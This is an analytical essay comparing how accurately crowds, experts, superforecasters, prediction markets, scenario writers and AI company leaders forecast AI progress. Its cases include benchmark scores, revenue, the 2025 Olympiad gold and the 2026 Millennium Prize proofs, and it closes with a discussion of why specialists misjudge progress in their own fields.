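The forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt commissioned before the XPT show how far skilled generalists underestimated AI. In August 2021 Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part, competing for $5,000 in prizes on each benchmark.

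### Steinhardt's contests

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% chance. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected it to nearly double in a year, but it rose sevenfold, to 50.3%. Google published that result on the last day that counted, and the forecasters would have looked far more accurate if the paper had come out a day later.

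Better-paid forecasters also underestimated progress. Steinhardt gave about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The group put the chance of a score above 50% at only about one in four, and AI passed that level four years early. Steinhardt had expected even less, and he found the Hypermind crowd's prediction of 52% for 2025 surprisingly high.

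Steinhardt then made forecasts for June 2023 and explained them in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). On MATH, extending the recent pace gave 85%. Steinhardt expected progress to slow to about 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. After seeing the Metaculus crowd's forecast of 74%, Steinhardt moved up to 73%. On MMLU, Steinhardt forecast 82%, and Metaculus's forecast was similar.

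The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The previous July, Hypermind's forecasters had predicted 64.1% and 72.5%, which were too low by 5.5 and 13.9 percentage points. *AI forecasting two years in* ranks Metaculus and Steinhardt roughly equal first, followed by the XPT's domain experts, the XPT's superforecasters and then Hypermind.

The tie for first place is less impressive because Steinhardt had adjusted the MATH forecast towards Metaculus's. The XPT groups' places were provisional. Participants had made forecasts for 2024, so in 2023 Steinhardt judged them by how far their forecasts were from Metaculus's latest forecast for 2024. The actual results later confirmed that the experts had done better than the superforecasters.

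A year earlier, Steinhardt had believed that experts underestimated progress more than generalists did, an impression he got from hallway conversations. The XPT's experts, by contrast, wrote down probabilities and could win money for accuracy. Experts' casual remarks may therefore be a poor guide to their careful forecasts.

Some participants had information that wasn't public. One forecaster who entered both Hypermind's contest and the XPT commented that they skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for many months before its release. If a few people with such knowledge had answered, they could have made a crowd of generalists look much better at forecasting than it was.

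### Metaculus's record on AI

Metaculus forecasts were less accurate over longer periods. In July 2022 its crowd expected a MATH score of 88% by June 2025. A Metaculus question posed by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% six months before that date. The crowd's last forecast on Barnett's question was close, at 95%, but people could keep updating their forecasts until the day the question closed.

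A larger test began in 2019, when Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on 111 questions about AI. Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks, the measure most relevant to what AI can do. It overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices. These errors cancelled out, so the crowd showed no bias across all the questions.

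Prieto measured accuracy with a version of the log score in which zero is no better than spreading probability evenly over all possible answers. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 on all of Metaculus's numerical questions, though the AI questions may have been harder. In an earlier series of AI questions, a smaller group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77, but on a different set of only 11 numerical questions. Metaculus also analyzed 152 AI questions and found that its crowd did better than chance but worse than on the site as a whole.

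Some of the tournament's questions had little to do with AI. For example, one measure of computing power covered the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT came out, so Prieto's figures provide little evidence of how well the crowd has done since.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited anyone to forecast how AI would progress in 2025. It recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and 421 people answered. According to the research group Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience with AI, but most of those had five years or less. The respondents were therefore neither a sample of the public nor a panel of senior experts. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, much earlier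 than the 2047 date from the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

The survey asked about five benchmarks, the companies' revenue and public opinion. RE-Bench is a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which a score of 1 matches a standard set by human experts. SWE-bench Verified tests repairs to real Python software, Cybench uses problems from hacking contests, and OSWorld tests simple tasks on a computer.

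| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the current rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

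These are good forecasts of the benchmarks, particularly compared with those of Steinhardt's contestants. A forecast of no change would have been far off. But the FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks from the table, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to 24%. About two-thirds of the ranked respondents answered after that. The RE-Bench result also comes from a single model on five of the seven problems, and a stronger model might have scored higher.

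The median respondent underestimated revenue by almost half, the largest error in money terms. The starting figure was out of date, since the three companies' true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that rate would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. The underestimate is striking because respondents expected machines to surpass human workers within about five years. They also expected public worry about technology to grow several times more than it did.

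Respondents to the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to tell whether poor judgement or luck explains the score.

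Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. A year of benchmark results therefore did not help show which group was right about human-level AI. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the research group that helped analyse the survey says the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest human-level AI in 2030, but the two groups' similar accuracy is a good reason not to draw that conclusion.

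Several members of the AI Futures Project entered the contest, and the highest-ranked of those who agreed to be named came 10th out of 413. Another member, Eli Lifland, chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, so he kept his own result anonymous. AI researchers and superforecasters did not answer as separate groups, so the results can't show whether these volunteers would have beaten either group.

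A second round, with questions about 2026, closed on 25 January 2026, and most of its answers are not yet known. One question is how quickly the length of software tasks that AI can complete will double, as measured by METR. In Manifold's copy of the question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders spread about 70% of their probability almost evenly over four ranges, from less than 3 months to 4.5 months. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months falls within that span, but the traders had little confidence in any one range.

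Forecasters who did well one year have not always done well the next. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the 2025 contest. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The earlier trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and she raised the figure in case progress was speeding up, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. By early March she thought 24 hours was clearly too low.

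### Scenarios scored as forecasts

A scenario describes one possible future in detail, usually without probabilities. The best-known one about AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In the story, a fictional American company automates its own programming in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

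Kokotajlo already had a reputation for this kind of writing. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story that anticipated American export controls on AI chips. Some advances came sooner than it predicted. It had AI matching expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was ranking in the top tenth of an online league by late 2022. The story can't be given a Brier score, and it has the same selection problem as H. G. Wells's *Anticipations*.

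*AI 2027* is easier to check because AI Futures Project included numerical predictions in it and has since graded them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall. Progress on a measure is at 75% of that pace, for example, if a score predicted for nine months after publication arrives after twelve. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

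The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Treating each of the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred to average within categories first, because seven of the predictions were about computing power. One measure, the length of software tasks that AI could complete, was growing at 104% of the pace in the authors' original model but at 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more generous, judging that events were only about a month behind the story's predictions for mid-2025.

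By August 2026 the authors had raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may come from a change in what they counted, since *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) drops the older predictions, including the benchmark scores predicted for mid-2025 that were reached late. The update also lists some predictions that failed. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the story, and the poll the authors had chosen showed no growth in public concern about AI.

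Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's help, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which put events five months ahead of the story on that measure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given this less than a 4% chance.

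So if METR is right, the 2025 story was closer on this point than the more careful model its authors built afterwards. They had also pushed their expected dates back during 2025, as progress fell behind the story, and then had to bring them forward again. Being ahead or behind for a few months may be weak evidence about a forecast whose main event is still to come.

A pace below 100% also does not mean that the authors' forecast was too early. They wrote the story around the single most likely course of events, and someone can think 2027 is the most likely year for an event while giving a more than 50% chance that it will come later.

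The results of other scorecards depend just as much on which predictions are graded. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, who expected AGI by 2027. It counts three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as still open or too early to grade. The wrong one was that freely available models would become less important. The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions for the coming year and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses between 2018 and 2025. Full hits make up 48% of the total, but without probabilities to show how bold the predictions were, nobody can tell whether that is a good rate.

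### How far off were the company leaders?

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts by AI company leaders with those of other groups over the previous 18 months. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and that company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18 months.

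Todd's strongest evidence that most people's forecasts were too slow is AI's score on FrontierMath, which had reached 94% by September 2026. LEAP's median expert expected 75% for 2030. Todd, who sits on that panel and expected faster progress than most of its members, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* put its leading company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

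The ranking of the groups is less certain than the general finding. As in the XPT, the more optimistic groups may have done better only because progress was fast in this period. The superforecasters did not always predict the slowest progress, and gave an earlier date than LEAP's experts for METR's eight-hour tasks. Todd also had a personal interest in the result, having argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, though most of the article is about where Todd's own forecasts fell short.

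AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much harsher view of the leaders. By September 2026 it had settled five of the 11 forecasts it tracks, counting four as missed and one, which did not come from a company leader, as a success. Three of the four misses came from company leaders: Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code.

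This sample is biased against the leaders. The site picks "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be bold, and those with short deadlines are settled first. A forecast that AGI will take five to ten years, such as the one the site lists for Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, can't be proved wrong yet. The site also treats hedged remarks as firm predictions. Altman had written that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. The site counts this as wrong, but it could still have been a sensible forecast.

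The site graded the fourth miss on something other than the original claim. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The site graded this by counting radiologists, whose number in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase was a good reason not to follow Hinton's advice, but it doesn't measure how well AI could read a scan in 2021.

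### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first deadline was September 2025 at the latest, and the second was March 2026.

Amodei did not limit the claim to Anthropic, and most listeners took it to be about programming in general. The forecast failed on that reading, because many programmers were still writing most of their own code in September 2025. In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast had already come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. That claim is much narrower, since it covers only the firms most likely to use AI heavily.

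Better evidence about Anthropic came when the company prepared to sell shares to the public. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's amended filing with the US securities regulator. Companies can be sued for false statements in such filings, so the figure is more trustworthy than a remark on stage, although Anthropic also had a reason to impress investors. The figure covers a single month and doesn't show when the share first passed 90%.

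AI's share of code can also reach 90% without people doing any less of their former work. According to the same filing, the daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day by hand while the total has risen from 100 to 4,500, AI's share is 98%. Share of code is easy to count, but it rises whenever AI produces more code, whether or not anyone needed it.

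September 2026 was 18 months after Amodei spoke, three times the six months he forecast. If we count only Anthropic's code and ignore his October 2025 statement, his forecast falls at the far end of Todd's range. By that count he was off by about a year, much closer than a forecast of 2030 would have been. But if leaders' longer forecasts were wrong by the same factor, an invention they expected in five years would take fifteen, and an error that looks small in today's scorecards would grow to ten years.

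## Two milestones in machine mathematics, forecast by every group

Most scorecards cover only one group or compare groups that answered different questions. Two events in mathematics come closer to a common test, because experts, superforecasters and prediction markets all gave probabilities for them in advance. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026.

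### Gold at the Olympiad

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, who get six problems over two days. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four, just short of a gold medal. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that a model had solved five, enough for a gold medal, and Google DeepMind reported the same score two days later.

Three years earlier, the XPT's experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and its superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Their log scores are −2.45 and −3.77 (closer to zero is better). Both groups thought gold very unlikely, but the experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters', a wider gap than on any of the three language-model benchmarks.

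Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about the same event a few months before the XPT opened. Christiano is a machine-learning researcher. Yudkowsky is a self-taught writer on the dangers of AI who works outside academic research. He had been thinking about AI for two decades, so he was hardly a layperson. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of an AI winning gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%.

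The two numbers describe slightly different events. Yudkowsky meant that the ability would exist by the end of 2025, and he would have accepted good results on past Olympiad problems that the AI had not trained on. Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he explains that he first said less than 4% for the end of 2025, then raised his estimate after looking at real problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky's easier test may explain part of the gap, but it didn't affect who won, because the gold-level systems also met Christiano's stricter condition.

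Yudkowsky and Christiano bet one "bit" of credibility, which is a factor of two. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by 16 to 8, or two to one. If AI had failed, that person should have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one. Christiano added that neither had thought carefully about the question, so readers could reasonably not change their minds much either way.

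Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these Olympiads. In 2024 Google DeepMind's system solved problem 6, which only five contestants solved. But Christiano had set a rule in advance for choosing the hardest problem. Under that rule, it was problem 3 whenever problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as in 2024, and the AI failed to solve problem 3. In 2025 the hardest problem under the rule was problem 6, which neither company solved. The event therefore never happened by Christiano's rule, but a judge who chose the hardest problem after seeing the results might well have said that it happened in 2024, a year before the gold.

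Traders on Manifold were much more optimistic than any of these forecasters. A commenter under Christiano's post reported betting the price down from 58% to 40% and said the bet "seems like a steal on the merits". Even 40% was 2.5 times Yudkowsky's 16% and more than 17 times the superforecasters' figure. But the market was so thin that one person could move it 18 percentage points, and the commenter complained that the bet would tie up their play money for years.

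The market was considerably more accurate a year ahead than in the final days. The odds were 69% around the time of the near miss in 2024 and 50% about a week before the announcement in 2025, then fell to about 26%. A forecast of 69% has a Brier score of 0.10 and one of 26% has 0.55 (lower is better). The odds fell because both companies had kept their preparations quiet, and traders, who had heard of nobody making an attempt, took the silence for a lack of progress. The public evidence was discouraging too. Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that the best general-purpose models could solve only two of the six problems on the similar US contest.

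| Forecaster | When | Chance of gold | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, after the commenter's bet | Early in the market | 40% | −0.92 |
| Yudkowsky | Early 2022 | More than 16% | −1.83 or better |
| XPT experts | Mid to late 2022 | 8.6% | −2.45 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | −2.53 |
| XPT superforecasters | Mid to late 2022 | 2.3% | −3.77 |

Some individuals bet real money, as in the forum post *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. A commenter there put the chance at 30–35% for an AI that had not trained on earlier contest problems. Like other famous successes, such bets are weak evidence of how well enthusiasts forecast in general.

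### From school problems to prize problems

By 2025, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems, the Poincaré conjecture. Another, the Navier–Stokes problem, is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time under the equations for the motion of fluids. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that it can. OpenAI published the proof on 8 September 2026 with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

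The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs (Kai Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

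AI researchers had expected to wait much longer. In the ESPAI survey of December 2024, according to Todd, the median date for a 50% chance of AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. That date can't be compared directly with a market's probability for 2030. If the chance were the same every year, it would imply about 11% by the end of 2029 and about 4% by September 2026. The researchers' actual forecasts may not have followed that pattern, but any plausible curve that reaches 50% in 2054 gives a low figure for 2026. Their question was also the broadest, since other famous open problems would have counted.

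The other forecasts date from the summer of 2025. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% in July, with 173 traders. In August, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) gave about 27% for the same period, from only 18 forecasters. LEAP's panel answered between 18 August and 15 September. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, and describes the three groups' forecasts as largely similar.

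| Forecast | Chance | Deadline | AI's part in the work | Confirmation required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | 31% | End of 2029 | The whole argument | A peer-reviewed paper, or the Clay Institute's acceptance |
| Metaculus | 27% | End of 2029 | AI works independently | A peer-reviewed paper |
| LEAP experts | 20.4% | End of 2030 | Substantial help is enough | A report by the Clay Institute |
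| LEAP superforecasters | 20.5% | End of 2030 | Substantial help is enough | A report by the Clay Institute |
| LEAP public | Similar | End of 2030 | Substantial help is enough | A report by the Clay Institute |

The median expert and the median superforecaster differed by a tenth of a percentage point, but individual experts disagreed far more. Murphy and colleagues found that a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less.

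### How large was the market's lead?

Manifold's 31% was 1.55 times the LEAP experts' 20%. This likelihood ratio measures how much the event should shift a reader's trust. A reader who had thought the market and the panel equally likely to be the better forecaster should now give the market a 61% chance (1.55 / 2.55), a small shift for such a dramatic event. The Olympiad result favoured Yudkowsky over Christiano by a larger ratio, and their bet was for only one bit, which is a ratio of 2.

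The two groups forecast different events, but the calculation treats them as the same. LEAP accepted a human proof with substantial help from AI, provided that most of a panel of five specialists agreed that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without it. Manifold required the AI to produce the whole argument. LEAP's event was easier in that respect, so its forecasters should have given the higher probability, and the market's real lead was larger than 1.55.

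The rules for confirming a solution have the opposite effect. Because of the Clay Institute's two-year wait, a proof would have to appear by the end of 2028, a year before Manifold's deadline, to count for LEAP by the end of 2030. Many of the panelists with low forecasts cited this wait, so some of their caution was about the Clay Institute rather than AI, though nobody can say how much.

The market price was uncertain. On the same day in July 2025, two Manifold markets titled *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 55% and 31% for 2025–2029. Their rules differed only in details, such as whether a preprint could determine the date. Measured against the LEAP experts, the first price would give a likelihood ratio of 2.75 and the second 1.55.

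A trader could have exploited the difference by buying "yes" at 31 cents in one market and "no" at 45 cents in the other. The pair would have cost 76 cents and paid a dollar if both markets resolved the same way. The opportunity lasted because the 55% market had only 46 traders, so even a small bet would have closed much of the gap, and the payout was years away and in play money. The main market had about 27 times as much trading, which makes its 31% the best of the three prices.

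Metaculus users' expectations also looked very different depending on the question. In November 2025, 230 forecasters on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) gave AI a 38% chance of beating humans to the next solution. Only 21 forecast when each of the remaining problems would be solved by either humans or machines. Their median date for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, which was 33 years too late, an error about as large as that of the AI researchers in ESPAI.

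Low forecasts were sometimes right. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa), 73 Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that an AI system would do so before July 2025, and none did.

### Insiders and the president of the Clay Institute

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, and expected to do so within a year or a year and a half, which meant by July 2026 at the latest. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president said AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of them. A rival company's AI solved Navier–Stokes two months after Hassabis's deadline. Both men were experts, Hassabis in the newest AI systems and the president in the mathematics, and the AI expert's forecast was more accurate.

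Hassabis also had an incentive to sound optimistic, which gave LEAP's panelists a reason to discount the remark. Panelists with high forecasts often cited it, while those with low ones mostly didn't mention it or dismissed it as corporate talk. Todd names former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who made his prediction in July 2025, as one of the few others to have predicted the mathematical advances. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Todd gave only a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027.

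OpenAI's own staff did not foresee the result a week ahead. On 1 September they set a model still in training to work on all six remaining problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The agents reached the result in about 88 hours.

False rumours that someone had already solved two of the problems had prompted the attempt. Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had solved a version of a related problem, about the Euler equations, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026). The article also gives OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's estimate of the cost, roughly $10 million. The date therefore depended partly on a false story and on a company's willingness to spend that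 much on pure mathematics, neither of which anyone could have forecast in 2025. This matters less for questions with a 2030 deadline, since somebody would have had three more years to try.

### How the questions may resolve

The proofs exist, but the forecasts may officially be scored as if they didn't. LEAP also asked about the end of 2027, and the median expert gave 10%. Under the Clay Institute's two-year rule, a proof from September 2026 comes too late, so that question should resolve as "no" although AI has solved two of the problems. Dan Mayland's 2%, based on that rule, will score better than the 50% of an expert who correctly foresaw what AI would do. The 2030 question could also resolve as "no", since seven years passed between publication and the prize for the Poincaré conjecture.

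The two proofs also fit different forecasting questions. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof, while Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That probably meets LEAP's test of substantial help but fails Manifold's test of autonomy. The Navier–Stokes proof is more likely to meet Manifold's and Metaculus's criteria once a journal publishes it.

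Even there, someone could object, because Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool for the related work with Alpöge. He asked whether the model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release. At first it could not rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped improve its models, but it later said Buckmaster's prompts had not influenced the system.

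### Why two events settle little

Manifold's traders gave the highest probability on both milestones of the groups compared here. They were far ahead of domain experts on the Olympiad (40% against 8.6%) and modestly ahead on the Millennium problems. The experts were well ahead of the superforecasters in 2022 but level with them in 2025. Members of the public, whom LEAP asked only about the prize problems, did about as well as both. The researchers in ESPAI came last, and they were asked the broadest question.

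A difference like the one between the market's 31% and the panel's 20% takes many questions to confirm. Suppose 31% is exactly the right probability for a series of such events. Each event that happens favours the market by 1.55 to one, and each that doesn't favours the panel by about 1.16 to one. On average, it would take about 90 independent questions before the evidence favoured the market by 20 to one.

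These two events are not independent. Both happened because AI systems got much better at long chains of reasoning, and many LEAP panelists with high forecasts for the prize problems cited the Olympiad gold medals of the month before.

Both events also happened, which favours whichever group is more optimistic. Two years earlier, the same optimism had led Manifold's traders astray on LK-99.

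## Why specialists forecast their own field too slowly or too fast

Specialists expected solar power and machines' mathematical ability to advance far more slowly than they did, but were too optimistic about carbon capture, laundry-folding robots and preventing the spread of cancer. Neither caution nor enthusiasm alone can explain both kinds of error, so a good explanation has to predict when specialists will underestimate progress and when they will overestimate it.

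### How much does expertise add?

Specialists may have little advantage in forecasting. In *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (1980), the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong argued that a small amount of expertise improves forecasts of change, but that any more adds almost nothing. He advised, "Don't hire the best expert, hire the cheapest expert." However, he thought experts were good at judging the present situation.

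In one study, psychologists with doctorates, trainees and undergraduates listened to ten-minute interviews with three clients and predicted how each client would fill in personality tests. The psychologists did no better than the trainees, but both groups beat the undergraduates. In another, the economist Alfred Cowles checked 90 forecasts of stock market changes that a Wall Street Journal editor made between 1902 and 1929, and found that 45 were right and 45 were wrong.

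Armstrong found only three studies in which experts were more accurate, all by small margins. He includes George Wise's study of old technology predictions because people with experience in the relevant field seemed to do slightly better. In his summary, however, Wise reports no relation between accuracy and expertise in the particular subject, so the advantage was tiny at most.

Much of Armstrong's evidence comes from finance and psychology, and share prices are an unfair test of expertise. Traders would already have acted on any public information that could predict a share's performance, so the price would reflect it. An analyst's failure to beat the market therefore doesn't show that an engineer can't forecast engineering. Armstrong wrote that his theory might not apply to every field.

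Some later results fit Armstrong's claim well. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), college graduates did far worse than experts and superforecasters, who were about equally accurate overall. On the AI benchmark questions, however, the experts gave the actual results at least twice as high a probability as the superforecasters did, even though the superforecasters surely had the modest knowledge of AI that Armstrong considered sufficient.

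Armstrong also suspected that a lot of expertise can make forecasts worse, because people who feel expert pay less attention to evidence against their views. He describes an experiment in which clinicians examined invented data and saw relationships that they expected but that were not there. In a related study, people with much less expertise used contrary evidence to become more accurate, while experts rejected it.

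If the same is true of technology, specialists should be slow to change their minds after a surprise. Between 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) did raise their estimates of AI's impact almost twice as much as the experts. But the superforecasters had started lower, so they had further to move.

### Experience without feedback

Experience produces reliable intuition only under two conditions, according to Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The situation must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the person must have enough opportunity to learn them. Kahneman had long documented errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree but agreed on both conditions. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns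 meet both, and some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback must be immediate and accurate.

Scientists rarely get prompt feedback on long-range technology forecasts. A 40-year-old scientist who told Japan's 1992 survey that something would happen in 2015 had to wait until age 63 to find out. The same scientist would have learned every week whether experiments were working, and could have become very good at judging them without getting any better at predicting dates. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. Their example is auditors, who may be good at checking money owed to a company but much less good at spotting signs of fraud. The oncologists who could hardly tell which cancer trials would succeed probably had the same kind of expertise.

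People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician in the early twentieth century who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and since he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his predictions come true. Similarly, a researcher whose method has failed for ten years has good evidence that the method doesn't work, but may conclude that the problem itself is nearly impossible. If somebody else then solved it by a different method, the researcher's forecast would turn out to be too slow.

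Kahneman and Klein go too far when they call long-term political forecasting "simply impossible". They rely on Philip Tetlock's finding that experts did no better than "untrained readers of newspapers", but that description seems to refer to his "dilettantes", most of whom were specialists in other subjects. Tetlock's experts clearly beat undergraduates. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions are also about intuition, which a forecast doesn't have to use. A learning curve, using only past prices and a formula, predicted solar power more accurately than the specialists did.

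A lack of feedback explains why the dates specialists predict are unreliable, but not why so many specialists were wrong in the same direction about mathematics and programming.

### Obstacles seen from close up

People who work on a problem know most about what is still unsolved. Suppose a specialist sees five obstacles to a new machine and gives each a 70% chance of being overcome within five years. If the obstacles are independent, the chance of overcoming all five is only 17%. If one advance would remove them all, the chance is 70%. Specialists who treat connected obstacles as independent will be too pessimistic. Something like this may have happened with language models, since the same technology improved essays, translation, programming and mathematics within a few years.

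Some forecasters have explained their errors in similar terms. Benjamin Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey thought OpenAI was unlikely to raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did raise it. A model could reach the higher rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to people with basic training. According to Epoch AI, many respondents argued that the first was too hard, which still seems right, but wrongly ruled out the second.

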